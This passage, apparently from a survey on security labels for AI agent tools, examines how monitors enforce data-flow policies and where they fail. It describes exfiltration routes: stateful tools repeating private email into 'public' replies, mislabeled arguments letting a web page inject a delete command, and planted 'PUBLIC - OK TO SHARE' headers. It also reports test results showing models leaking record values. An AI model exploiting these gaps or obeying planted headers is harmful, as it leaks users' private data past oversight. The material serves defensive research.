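Looking up the label when the agent makes the call leaves less time for it to go out of date, but adds a request and another point of failure. The label can still change between the lookup and the action, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a monitor for agents that detects risky pairs of calls and can replace them with one tool that performs both steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that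 this approach, combined with rewritten prompts, reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

The service that holds the resource is better able to close the gap. A chat server could compare a channel's members with the permitted readers and post the message in one indivisible operation. Even this doesn't help if someone joins the channel the next day and can read old messages.

### Tools that remember earlier calls

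A label on a tool's reply usually depends only on the current call, but a server may run for a whole session and keep data from earlier calls. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in CaMeL. A tool received a private email in one call and repeated the email's text in its reply to a later call. CaMeL labelled the second reply public, and its policy allowed the text to go to an untrusted recipient, although it refused to send the email there directly.

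The failure occurs only if the person who set up CaMeL listed the tool as free of side effects, which CaMeL accepts without checking. Resource and data item labels have the same weakness if they cover only what the current call opened. A session label is safer here because once the agent has read the private email, the session stays private whatever the tool returns later. But this protection fails if the tool retains data from another session, or if the email stayed in a variable and never raised the session label.

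A cautious monitor can treat each reply as containing everything the tool has received so far. In a test with a remote tool that kept data between calls, this stopped a leak that per-call labels had missed. It also blocked three public posts by a harmless version of the tool, while per-call labels blocked one.

Aun and colleagues propose running each call in temporary copies of the tool instead, and giving each copy only the data its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so remote tools still need the cautious labels.

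### Arguments with ambiguous names

An argument named `query` has different roles in different tools, so Fan and colleagues treat it cautiously, which can block harmless work. If a monitor treated `query` in the example agent's `search_code` as a command, the agent couldn't search for an error message it had found in a public issue. If someone copied the role "content" from `search_code` to a database tool's `query`, a web page could supply a command that deletes records.

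Ameur and colleagues compared human-assigned labels with those from a program that identifies authority-bearing arguments by name. A quarter of the arguments the program flagged didn't carry authority. It also missed at least 40% of the arguments that did, such as `saveScript`. Ambiguous names mostly affect argument labels, although a program that drafts tool labels from names can make the same mistake.

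An argument's role can also change when a server adds another argument. Desktop Commander added a flag named `isUrl`. If such a flag makes the server treat a file path as a web address, an argument that used to select a local file can now send data out.

### Labels that the model only reads

The failures so far concern labels that a program enforces. Some systems instead put a label such as "CONFIDENTIAL" in the text and rely on the model to respect it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested how such labels affect disclosure. An agent read a fictional customer record, then either messaged a remote agent or stopped. Its instructions forbade sending confidential or sensitive material without explicit permission.

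Each of ten records appeared with a confidential header, with no header, and with "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE". Four models saw each version four times, giving 480 trials. The table shows in how many of 40 trials the agent sent a message that contained, word for word, at least one of six values from the record, such as a name or an account number:

| Model | Confidential | No header | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
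| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

Three of the four models disclosed more with the public header. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was almost entirely in whether it sent a message, since every message it sent contained at least one of the values. The results can't show whether the confidential header reduces disclosure, because the models disclosed little or nothing without it. Mahapatra used one set of instructions and counted only exact copies, so the test would have missed a paraphrase.

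Sharing a record that is public isn't a mistake, but an attacker who can edit a record or web page can add the same header to it. Mahapatra didn't test such an attack. Adding the header would not change a label that a program stores separately from the text, unless the program assigns labels by reading the text.

### Refusing, pinning and limiting the network

The simplest protection against missing labels is to refuse anything without one. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a commercial product that gives each server a fixed list of permitted tools and checks the list at every call. If a mail server later adds a tool that deletes every message, the agent can't use it. But the owner also has to approve each useful new tool, and a list of names doesn't detect changes to a tool already on it. Refusing tools without hints as well would block more than half of the tools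 Afsar sampled, because they had none.

Pinning deals with changes to approved tools. The client stores each tool's definition and asks for approval again if it changes. Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have asked about existing tools in their sample, which covered 21 months:

| When the client asks again | Requests | Compatible but wider schemas accepted without asking |
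|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| The new schema may allow values that the old one didn't (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| The change would break old calls | 617 | 412 |

Full pinning produces about 51 approval requests per server, and SchemaCaps about 17. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 17 may lead users to approve without looking. They surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners, and could determine how six of them behaved. None of the six asked for approval again when a tool's input schema widened. VS Code, for example, links an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema widens.

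None of these rules detects new behaviour behind an unchanged definition. Pinning the exact software version does, but it also stops harmless calls after an update. In Kim and Kang's test of six waiting calls, exact pinning stopped all six, although three would have been safe on the new version. Their own system compared each call's effects across versions and stopped only the other three. It needs a reviewed profile for analysing each tool's code, but four profiles covered 32 releases, and only three of those releases needed further review.

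Owners also have to decide which servers to recheck. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found over 89 days that concentrating on servers that have changed before isn't enough. It recommends also checking every server periodically.

A network limit that lets a tool contact only approved hosts keeps it from sending data to an attacker's server, even if the tool is wrongly labeled "not a sink". Aun and colleagues tested this with 91 malicious versions of a note-reading tool that they generated. A list of approved hosts stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent the data to an approved one. In the example agent, a network limit would not stop T4, because the private files and the public pull request are both on GitHub. The limit would also make `fetch_page` far less useful, since the agent could open pages only on approved sites.

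### Are finer labels more brittle?

Finer labels depend on more details of a tool's interface. If a data item's label depends on a field named `repo`, an update that renames the field breaks the labelling function but leaves the label on the whole tool correct. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, input schemas changed far more often than hints.

But the hints stayed the same partly because they couldn't represent what had changed. When a tool gains an argument that sends data out, its old tool-level label becomes wrong but still looks intact. A monitor that requires a role for every argument can detect that the new argument has none and refuse the call. Argument-level labels therefore fail more often, but their failures are more likely to be false blocks that someone notices and fixes.

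A single wrong label also does less damage at a finer level. If a monitor wrongly treats `send_email`'s `recipient` as content, an attacker can redirect emails, but the checks on other tools still work. If it wrongly treats everything from `fetch_page` as trusted, every later call in the session may be unsafe. This advantage is smaller when a program writes the labels, because one error can affect many of them. For example, an error in the function that labels search hits can mislabel every private hit in every search.

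The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the worst-case tool label as a fallback. If a lookup fails or a result no longer matches its expected format, the monitor treats everything from `search_code` as untrusted and private. The monitor then wrongly blocks T3 until someone repairs the labelling function. The fallback gives no protection when the finer label is present but wrong.
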